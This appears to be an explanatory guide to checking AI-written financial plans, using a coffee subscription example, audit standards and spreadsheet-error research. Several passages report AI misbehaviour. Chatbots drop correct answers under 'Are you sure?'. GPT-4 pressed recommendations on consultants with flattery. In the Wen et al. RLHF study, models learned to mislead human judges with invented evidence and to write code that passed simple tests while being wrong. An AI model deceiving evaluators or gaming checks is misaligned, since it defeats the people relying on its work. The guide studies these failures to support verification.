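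New information can make a review much more productive, as it did in FinBalance when models received a software check showing which of their totals disagreed. A vague challenge adds no information and may introduce errors. Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices*, an opinion article by a contributor from Omni Calculator, describes results from the company's ORCA benchmark, which tests the free versions of AI models on calculations. ChatGPT 5.3 got 48.4% of the calculations right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53.2%, and Grok 4.20, the most accurate, got 70.4%. When a user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure?", Claude and ChatGPT switched to a wrong one 60% to 65% of the time.

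Omni Calculator makes calculators, and the article promotes its tool for building them, so the company benefits from evidence that chatbots calculate badly. The article also doesn't report how often the question turned a wrong answer into a right one. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 60% of its correct answers, its accuracy would fall by about 32 percentage points, and it would need to correct 68% of its wrong answers to get back to 53.2%.

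Models can also keep defending a recommendation after people question it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to decide which of an invented company's clothing brands deserved investment, and researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model responded with more statistics that supported it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but the conclusion did not change.

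This study is more relevant here than most because these consultants were professionals checking business analysis. But GPT-4 is an old model, and Walsh doesn't report how often the consultants caught its mistakes. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which avoids relying on the model's defence of its own answer.

A change of answer is evidence of an error only if the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose the owner asks whether the company can really win a customer for $40, and the model changes the figure to $55. If the model would have changed a correct figure just as readily, the change is no evidence that $40 was wrong, and $55 may be no better supported. If she had instead written that last month's advertising cost $120 per new customer, the model would have had a fact on which to base its revision.

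### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The seven runs that flagged everything in Panda's test used models from four developers. A company that submitted a correct set of accounts to all seven would have received seven reports of an error. The company might take this agreement as strong evidence, but it would reflect a tendency the models shared, at least under that prompt.

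People also share blind spots, though less than models do. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii. Students looked for errors alone, then met in teams of three to combine their findings and search again. Individuals caught 63% of the errors on average, and teams caught 83%.

If the students had missed errors independently, all three members of a team would have missed about 5% of the errors (0.37³), and teams would have caught 95%. The real teams caught fewer, probably because some errors were hard for almost everyone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) calculated a figure close to that of the real teams by combining the findings of every possible group of three students who had worked alone. The average group would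 have corrected 81% of the errors.

Three people still miss far fewer errors than one person does, 17% rather than 37%. But adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 20% of sound plans, independently of one another, 49% of sound plans will get at least one false alarm. A team that meets can discuss a doubtful warning and drop it, but a program that only collects three models' warnings can't.

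### How many errors people find in spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found 60% of the errors on average. In 14 laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets made errors in about 3.9% of cells, so people are much better at entering a formula correctly than at noticing an error in someone else's.

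Experience didn't make people much better at finding errors. In one study that Panko cites, people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspection sooner but found no more errors. Panko argues that reviewers become overconfident because they know about the errors they fixed but not the ones they missed.

Some errors that would matter in a business plan are easy to overlook. In an experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors and found 37% of them. A formula that added where it should have multiplied was noticed by 38% of the people, and a typing error in the data by 32%. None of the 11 checking programs he tried caught the typing error. Typing 8,800 customers instead of 8,000 in the coffee plan would be an error of this kind.

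Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe Anderson's results and report their own experiment, which used a task very similar to the coffee plan. Students had worked from a written description to build two-year income forecasts for a company that makes microwave slow cookers. They had unintentionally made 97 errors across 44 spreadsheets. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, without knowing whether it contained errors.

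The inspectors found 56% of the errors. They caught 69% of slips, where the builder had the right formula in mind but entered it wrongly. Planning mistakes, where the builder had the wrong formula or method in mind, made up 84% of all errors, and the inspectors caught only 48% of them.

Aurigemma and Panko also tested two programs that mark suspicious cells, Excel's own error checker and Spreadsheet Professional. Five students who knew where the errors were ran both programs and judged whether each error had received a useful flag. They counted five useful flags in 970 opportunities. Such programs look for things like a formula that differs from its neighbours, so they can miss a formula that is based on a misunderstanding but matches the cells around it.

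A study of 50 business spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson appears to contradict this, because automated tools found about 80% of the errors it identified. Some of those errors were found by software that maps a spreadsheet's structure, a kind of tool Aurigemma and Panko didn't test. But nobody knows how many errors the study missed. The inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and didn't speak to the people who built it, so they could easily have overlooked planning mistakes.

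When building workbooks, the strongest agents in MBABench-2.0 failed mainly by misreading instructions or showing poor judgement. Students missed similar planning mistakes about half the time, and checking programs missed them almost every time. If an agent budgets $40 of marketing for every customer instead of every new one, its formula will be the same in every year and no cell will look out of place. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the formula with what the owner asked for.

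Such a comparison takes time. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), students in Panko's 1999 experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas, and they were less successful with longer formulas. An AI tool can produce a large financial model in minutes. At the students' pace, inspecting one with 400 unique formulas would take 15 hours, and a reviewer who spent an hour on it would get through about 27.

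### Training that makes wrong answers harder to spot

In the spreadsheet experiments, people had made or planted the errors. A language model's errors may be harder to find if its training has rewarded answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. A wrong but convincing answer can therefore score highly.

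*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive. In one task, models answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers. In another, they wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. For the question task, the researchers tried training with scores based on people's judgements of similar arguments and with scores based on general preferences among chatbot answers.

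| Task and training scores | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. People spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on those from before training, or slightly more, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval rate.

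Part of the change was that the wrong answers became more consistent. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end, and people noticed. After training, it still made errors, but it contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence, so people could no longer rely on inconsistency to spot them.

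The programming task shows how this can happen. The researchers had no large set of human judgements for programs, so they rewarded the model when a program passed the two simplest available tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The trained model then wrote some incorrect programs that passed every test the reviewers wrote, even though those tests were not used in its training. For a financial plan, a similarly simple test is checking whether the totals add up.

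The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved finance. The reviewers also had limited time, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts would have done better. The experiment therefore can't show how often a current model's plan would mislead an accountant who has a day to read it.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. The models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Developers can train models this way on sums, which have right answers. Doing so is much harder for assumptions such as the coffee company's renewal rate, because nobody knows the right answer when the model writes the plan.

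## How can a multi-step calculation be verified?

Reading through a finished plan finds only some of its errors, and reviewers most often miss the misunderstandings that do the most damage. It is more reliable to run separate tests, each aimed at a particular kind of error. The coffee plan needs seven steps:

| Step | What the checker does | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels every figure as sourced, assumed or derived, and opens the sources | Figures without support, and documents that don't support them |
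| 2 | Recomputes the derived figures from the owner's instructions | Wrong arithmetic and misread instructions |
| 3 | Tests identities, units, periods and signs, and looks for plugs and typed numbers | Monthly costs treated as yearly, or costs added instead of subtracted |
| 4 | Inserts a known error | Checks that cannot fail |
| 5 | Compares assumptions with evidence outside the plan | Typical values and wishful ones |
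| 6 | Varies the assumptions that matter | Conclusions that depend on a doubtful figure |
| 7 | Records the checks and the gaps | Misplaced trust in untested lines |

### Verification and validation

British government analysts follow the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced a 2015 edition and adds advice on AI. *The AQuA Book* defines verification as checking that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and distinguishes this from validation, which is checking that the analysis suits its intended use.

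Suppose a lender wants to know whether the coffee company can make $50,000 of loan payments during year 2. The plan could pass every verification test without showing this, because it tracks profit, not cash. Customers pay in January for coffee that the company buys and ships through December, so its bank balance will probably be lowest just before the next January. The lender needs a monthly cash forecast, and correcting formulas in the yearly table won't produce one.

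Recomputing totals, testing identities and inserting errors are forms of verification. Comparing assumptions with outside evidence and finding where the conclusion reverses are mostly forms of validation.

The Government Analysis Function also requires the person who formally checks an analysis to be independent of the person who produced it, even when the work is quick and simple. Analysts should test their own work as well, and a model can do the same, but someone else has to take responsibility for the result.

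### Step 1: label every figure and open the sources

The checker goes through the plan and gives every figure one of three labels. For year 2, the result might look like this:

| Figure | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Price, $300 | Sourced | The company's price list |
| Supply cost per customer, $120 | Sourced | The roaster's written quotation |
| Customers, 4,000 | Assumed | None yet |
| Share of customers who leave, 0% | Assumed | None yet |
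| Marketing per new customer, $40 | Assumed | A survey that the model mentioned but didn't supply |
| Other costs, $420,000 | Assumed | None yet |
| Revenue, total supply cost, gross profit, marketing, profit | Derived | Calculated from the rows above |

The original plan doesn't list the share of customers who leave or the $40 figure. The checker finds both by asking how the model got from 4,000 customers to $80,000 in marketing.

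Auditors distinguish data from assumptions in a similar way. *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (AASC, 2019), which reprints the international standard on accounting estimates, defines data as information that someone can observe directly or obtain from an outside party. It treats judgements about future conditions as assumptions. But a forecast from an outside source counts as data, so a published prediction that coffee subscriptions will grow by 20% would count even though nobody has observed the growth. A "sourced" label therefore shows where a figure came from but does not show that the figure is right.

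The checker has to open each source, because models often cite the wrong document beside a correct figure, as they did in FinBalance. Suppose the roaster's quotation does list $120 but expires at the end of year 1. It then supports the figure for only one of the three years. If the roaster charges $130 in year 2, profit falls by $40,000.

The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of assumptions that describes each one, estimates its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who approved it. This is useful for an AI-written plan. The lender should know if neither the owner nor her accountant will put a name beside the $40.

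### Step 2: recompute the derived figures

The checker then recalculates the plan from the inputs, on a fresh sheet or in a short program, without looking at the plan's totals, because people can easily stop looking for mistakes once a calculation gives the number they expect.

Let N be this year's customers, M last year's customers, L the share of last year's customers who leave, a the marketing cost per new customer, and O other costs. Then:

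- new customers = N − (1 − L) × M
- profit = N × ($300 − $120) − a × new customers − O

If no customers leave, year 2 has 4,000 − 2,000 = 2,000 new customers. Profit is $720,000 − $80,000 − $420,000 = $220,000. The checker should finish this calculation before comparing the result with the plan.

If the two figures differ, the size of the difference often helps identify the cause. Suppose the plan shows $140,000, a difference of $80,000. Dividing by the $40 marketing cost gives 2,000, the number of existing customers, so the plan probably includes marketing costs for every customer instead of only new ones. Adding a cost instead of subtracting it raises the profit by twice the cost. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, as when someone types $1,020,000 instead of $1,200,000.

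The checker must take the formulas from the owner's instructions, not from the plan, because copying the plan's marketing formula into a new sheet will produce the same $140,000.

A second AI agent can rebuild the calculation cheaply. Poeltl and colleagues spent more than $57,000 on about 2,000 attempts at building workbooks, or roughly $28 each. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that a human expert needs 8 to 10 hours for a discounted cash flow model and 13 to 16 hours for a three-statement model. Once the agent has finished, a person can focus on the lines where the two versions differ. But agents often misread an instruction in the same way, so the person should also check the most important formulas against the owner's request, even where the versions agree.

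### Letting software do the arithmetic

Much of this checking is easier if the model never calculates totals itself. The model proposes formulas, ordinary software evaluates them, and a person reads the formulas. The results are exact apart from tiny rounding differences, and the same inputs always give the same outputs. A model that writes its totals as text may give different ones when run again.

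In FinBalance, using software to add up DeepSeek Chat's own entries produced far more correct balance sheets than the model did by itself, although a current model that checks its sums as it goes would probably gain less.

Newer agents still make many errors when they use software for their calculations. The agents in MBABench-2.0 worked in spreadsheets, and those that Lu and colleagues tested had access to Python. Neither study ran the same agents without software, so we can't tell from them how much the software helped.

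Software calculates just as accurately when an instruction has been misread or an assumption is wrong. In one workbook that Poeltl and colleagues describe, an agent compared a company's gross profit with its budget. The actual figure included other operating income and the budgeted figure didn't, so the comparison would be misleading even if the subtraction were correct.

Formulas make a misreading easier to find if someone reads them. A reader can easily compare "Marketing = customers × $40" with the owner's sentence, but a typed figure of $160,000 doesn't show how the model interpreted her.

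### Step 3: test identities, units, periods and signs

ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) draws on seven organisations' standards for building spreadsheets. It recommends an equality check wherever a workbook separately calculates two figures that should match, and a master check that warns the user if any other check fails.

Each equality check needs a small tolerance, because computers store most decimal fractions approximately and two correct totals can differ by a tiny part of a cent. One dollar is more than enough for the coffee plan. A tolerance of 1% of revenue would be too loose, because in year 2 it would be $12,000, as large as the loss when 30% of customers leave and replacements cost $120.

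Errors in units and signs can leave every identity intact:

| Year 2 error | Profit shown |
|---|---|
| None | $220,000 |
| Monthly supply cost of $10 used as the yearly cost | $660,000 |
| Marketing entered as −$80,000 and then subtracted | $380,000 |

Writing the units beside each figure shows why the $660,000 is wrong. Multiplying 4,000 customers by $10 per customer per month gives $40,000 per month, so subtracting it from a year's revenue mixes monthly and yearly amounts. ICAEW recommends labelling every value with its unit and using one sign convention throughout, such as making all costs negative or all positive.

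Mistakes about time periods are harder to spot. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of a cost that averages $100 a day over the whole week but falls only on weekdays. The cost for each weekday should be $140, since 5 × $140 = 7 × $100. An agent that charges $100 on weekdays and nothing at weekends records $500 a week instead of $700. The checker can catch this by comparing the week's recorded total with seven times the daily average.

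The next check is for numbers typed into formulas, which modellers call hardcoding. ICAEW accepts this for a constant such as 24 hours in a day, but never for a value that could foreseeably change. A quick test is to raise the marketing cost from $40 to $41. Total marketing spending should rise by $2,000 in year 2 and $4,000 in year 3. If either year's total doesn't change, its formula probably contains a typed $40.

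When a row uses the same formula in every cell, the checker needs to read it only once. The coffee plan has 15 derived cells in five rows. If the plan includes a year 0 with no customers, the same marketing formula works in every year, so the checker needs to read only five formulas.

Some plugs can be recognized by a formula that subtracts everything else from a total. ICAEW advises against balancing calculations that make a list of figures reach a desired target, but it recommends calculating the last share from the others when a set of shares must total 100%. This is reasonable because the shares total 100% by definition. If the other shares wrongly total 110%, however, the last becomes −10%, so the workbook should also check that no share is negative.

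Checking formulas won't reveal a plug that someone typed as a plain number. To verify the $740,000 of other costs in year 3, the checker has to ask for the components and compare them with documents such as the lease and the salary offers.

Passing most of these tests isn't enough if a basic identity fails. Lu and colleagues describe a workbook that passed 96% of their criteria although its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. They capped its score at 40 out of 100 because the model was unusable.

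### Step 4: insert an error on purpose

If every check passes, the plan may be sound or the checks may not work. To test the checks, the checker copies the workbook, chooses an error, writes down which check should catch it, and then introduces the error to see whether that check fails. Software engineers test their own checks this way and call it mutation testing.

| Error inserted in the copy | What should catch it |
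|---|---|
| $1,250,000 typed over year 2 revenue | Revenue = customers × price |
| The word "unknown" typed in the price cell | The master check |
| $10,000 added to an asset | Assets = liabilities + equity |
| Marketing charged on every customer | Recomputing from the owner's instructions |
| 8,800 customers typed in year 3 instead of 8,000 | Comparison with the owner's request |

If the master check still shows OK when the price cell contains a word, it is ignoring broken formulas, as the flags do in dozens of MBABench-2.0 workbooks. If the balance sheet still balances after someone adds $10,000 to an asset, the equity formula is probably a plug, set to whatever amount makes the sheet balance. The last two errors should not make any identity fail, so passing every identity can't rule them out.

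Inserted errors can also test people. The Government Analysis Function reports that Britain's energy department trains its checkers on a model containing deliberate errors. Planted errors can also be used to roughly estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose someone plants ten errors, and a reviewer finds six of them along with three real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 60% of the real errors, so there were about 3 / 0.6 = 5 and about two remain.

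Real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, because people tend to plant slips, such as a wrong cell reference, which inspectors catch more often than planning mistakes. If the reviewer finds only 30% of the real errors, finding three would suggest that there are ten in all. The estimate is more useful as a warning that errors remain than as a count of them.

The planted errors should be clearly labeled and kept only in the copy. ICAEW warns that made-up data accidentally left in a finished model can cause serious errors.

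### Step 5: compare the assumptions with outside evidence

Auditors have a well-developed method for testing figures that nobody can look up. The current international standard is *ISA 540 (Revised)*, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in 2018 for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition, *ISA (UK) 540* (2025), last updated that September. In its response to an IAASB consultation, the FRC (2026) judged that the revised standard had largely achieved its purpose.

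Under the IAASB standard, an auditor must test an estimate in at least one of three ways. The standard covers estimates in company accounts, such as how much customers will fail to pay, rather than business plans, but all three methods work for the coffee plan.

One way is to wait and compare the calculation with what happens. If the owner requests her plan in November of year 1 and the lender can delay until February, the January payments will show how many customers renewed. This is strong evidence and takes almost no effort to get. But waiting can't help the lender check the figure of 8,000 customers in year 3, because the actual number won't be known for two years.

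Another approach is to test how the company made the estimate. The auditor checks whether the method is suitable, the calculation accurate, and the data relevant and reliable. The auditor also checks whether the assumptions agree with each other and with the rest of the business. Suppose the plan has 4,000 customers in year 2, but the owner is negotiating a supply contract for only 3,000. Either one of those numbers is wrong, or she has a reason that the plan doesn't mention.

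The remaining way is for auditors to develop their own estimate or range. Suppose the owner ran a pilot before launch, with two advertising campaigns that cost $4,800 each. One brought in 60 subscribers, at $80 each, and the other brought in 40, at $120 each, so the average cost per subscriber was $96. After a year, 70 of the 100 subscribers renewed. With a sample that small, the share who leave could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, using the usual 95% margin of error.

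Under the standard, a range may include only amounts that sufficient evidence supports and that the auditor considers reasonable. The checker can therefore defend a range of $80 to $120 for the cost of winning a new customer, but can't extend it down to $40 just to include the plan's figure. The pilot is also imperfect evidence, because its first subscribers may have been friends of the owner, who would cost less to win and be more likely to renew than strangers.

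Auditors must also avoid favouring evidence that supports the estimate. Someone who searches for "$40 to acquire a subscriber" will find businesses where it costs $40. A fairer test is to search for acquisition costs in coffee subscriptions and record every credible result.

When a company has no records, a reviewer can compare the plan's assumptions with figures from similar firms and published ranges. This can reveal an implausible assumption, but as with discount rates, a figure inside the range may still be a typical value that the model didn't derive from information about the company.

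Several assumptions can each be reasonable and still produce an unreasonable plan. The AASC text gives the example of a company that sets a suitable range for each assumption and then always picks the most favourable end, which may indicate bias. With 21% of customers leaving and $80 per new customer, the coffee company makes $106,400 in year 2. With 30% and $96, it makes $50,400. With 39% and $120, it loses $33,600. Both extremes are less likely than the separate ranges suggest, because two figures would have to be at the ends of their ranges at once, but an owner who wants a loan has a reason to present the $106,400 result.

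After the plan has run for a year, the owner can compare its estimates with the actual results. Auditors have to make the same comparison for earlier estimates, though not to blame anyone for judgements that were sensible at the time. If the owner keeps the model's original plan, she can see which assumptions were furthest from the results before she asks the model for a new plan.

### Step 6: find where the conclusion reverses

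Uncertainty about an assumption matters only if it could change the decision. With 4,000 customers in year 2 and all other assumptions as written, the profit formula simplifies to

profit = $300,000 − 2,000 × (1 + L) × a

The $300,000 is gross profit minus other costs, and 2,000 × (1 + L) is the number of new customers. Trying several values of L and a gives this table:

| Share who leave | $40 per new customer | $80 | $120 |
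|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $220,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| 20% | $204,000 | $108,000 | $12,000 |
| 30% | $196,000 | $92,000 | −$12,000 |
| 40% | $188,000 | $76,000 | −$36,000 |

This is a sensitivity analysis. Setting profit to zero gives the break-even cost of a new customer:

a = $150 / (1 + L)

With 30% of customers leaving, the company breaks even at about $115. With nobody leaving, it breaks even at $150.

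Changing one assumption at a time would have made the plan look safe. At a marketing cost of $40 per new customer, the company still makes $140,000 in year 2 if all 2,000 existing customers leave, so no renewal rate can produce a loss. If nobody leaves, the marketing cost would have to almost quadruple to produce one. The loss appears only when both assumptions change, as the pilot suggests they will.

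Each assumption should vary over the range that the evidence supports. Another common shortcut, changing every input by 10%, can miss large effects. In year 2, a 10% higher marketing cost per new customer reduces profit by only $8,000, compared with $120,000 for a 10% lower price and $56,000 for 10% fewer customers. But a 10% change only covers marketing costs of $36 to $44, while the evidence supports $80 to $120. Going from $40 to $120 reduces profit by $160,000 even if no customers leave. A 10% change in the share of customers who leave has no effect, because the assumed share is zero.

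The formula also assumes that the company will replace every customer who leaves. If it wins only the 2,000 new customers in the original plan and 30% of the old ones leave, it will have 3,400 customers, not 4,000. At the pilot's average cost of $96 per new customer, profit is then zero instead of $50,400. Replacing the customers who leave is worthwhile because each new customer brings in $180 of gross profit.

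Zero profit may also be the wrong threshold. A lender who expects $50,000 of loan payments needs the company to earn at least that much, ignoring tax and the timing of cash. At $96 and with full replacement, the company earns $50,400, which is only $400 more than the payments. The plan had appeared to cover them more than four times over.

A loss in one of these tests doesn't mean the workbook contains a mistake. ICAEW distinguishes checks that find errors from alerts that point to business problems, such as a loss or a broken loan condition. The −$12,000 in the table should trigger an alert while all the checks pass.

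Changing the inputs is another way to test the formulas. ICAEW recommends writing down the expected effect on the results before changing anything, as in the earlier test with a price of $270.

### Step 7: record what was tested and what was not

The Government Analysis Function expects analysts to record the checks they have completed, any that are outstanding, and any corrections with their effect on the results. A short statement for readers should describe the limitations. For the coffee plan, the record could fit on one page:

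| Part of the plan | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Compared with the price list | Agrees |
| Supply cost | Opened the quotation | Agrees, but covers year 1 only |
| Profit, all years | Recomputed from the owner's instructions | Agrees to the dollar |
| Checks in the workbook | Inserted five errors | The three expected to trigger a workbook check did so |
| Customers who leave, year 2 | Compared with the pilot | Changed from 0% to 30% |
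| Marketing per new customer, year 2 | Compared with the pilot | Changed from $40 to $96 |
| Other costs, years 2 and 3 | None | Not tested |
| 8,000 customers in year 3 | None | Not tested |

The record should also include the effect of the two changes, which reduced year 2 profit from $220,000 to $50,400, and give an expiry date for the plan. The Function suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use an analysis without reviewing it. The end of January in year 2 would be sensible here, because by then the owner will know how many customers have renewed.

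Without the last two rows, a lender who saw this many checks might reasonably assume that every line of the plan had been tested. In year 3, other costs of $740,000 are larger than the planned profit, so a 10% error in them would matter more than most errors the arithmetic checks could find.

### How much checking a decision needs

The British government guidance *Quality assuring analysis* applies quality checks even to "back-of-napkin-type calculations", but the amount of checking should depend on the risk. The Government Analysis Function defines risk as how likely an error is combined with how much harm it would do. The factors listed in the guidance include how complex the analysis is, how new the method is, and whether the decision depends on this analysis alone. For AI and other systems whose workings users can't see, the guidance places more weight on having experts assess the outputs.

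A rough estimate takes only a few minutes to check. If the owner is deciding whether a coffee subscription is worth a weekend of research, she can list the assumptions, recompute year 2 with a calculator, and work out the break-even cost of gaining a customer. If that cost is $115 and she expects to spend about $100 on advertising per new customer, the idea is worth the weekend but not yet worth signing a lease for. Government rules would still require a second person to check the sums, but an owner working alone can reasonably skip that when the most she can lose is a weekend.

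For a lending decision, all seven steps are worth doing, and the checker should have no stake in the loan. The lender should get the quotation, the lease and the card processor's report from the people who issued them, and ask for a monthly cash forecast. The plan depends heavily on renewals and marketing, so those two assumptions deserve more time than formatting the workbook or rechecking the addition.

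The cost of checking must be proportionate to the possible loss. If a failed loan would cost the lender $100,000, $3,000 of checking pays for itself when it reduces the chance of that loss by more than three percentage points. This calculation leaves out the profit lost if the checks lead the lender to refuse a sound loan. That possible loss is a reason to investigate a warning before acting on it.

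Auditors adjust their work in the same way. The FRC has issued guidance to help auditors scale the standards to small and medium-sized companies, and ISA 540 allows a simple test for a simple estimate. If a company owes its staff bonuses at year-end and pays them soon afterwards, the auditor can often just look at the payments. A lender unsure about the coffee company's renewals can use the same approach by lending part of the money now and the rest after the January payments arrive.
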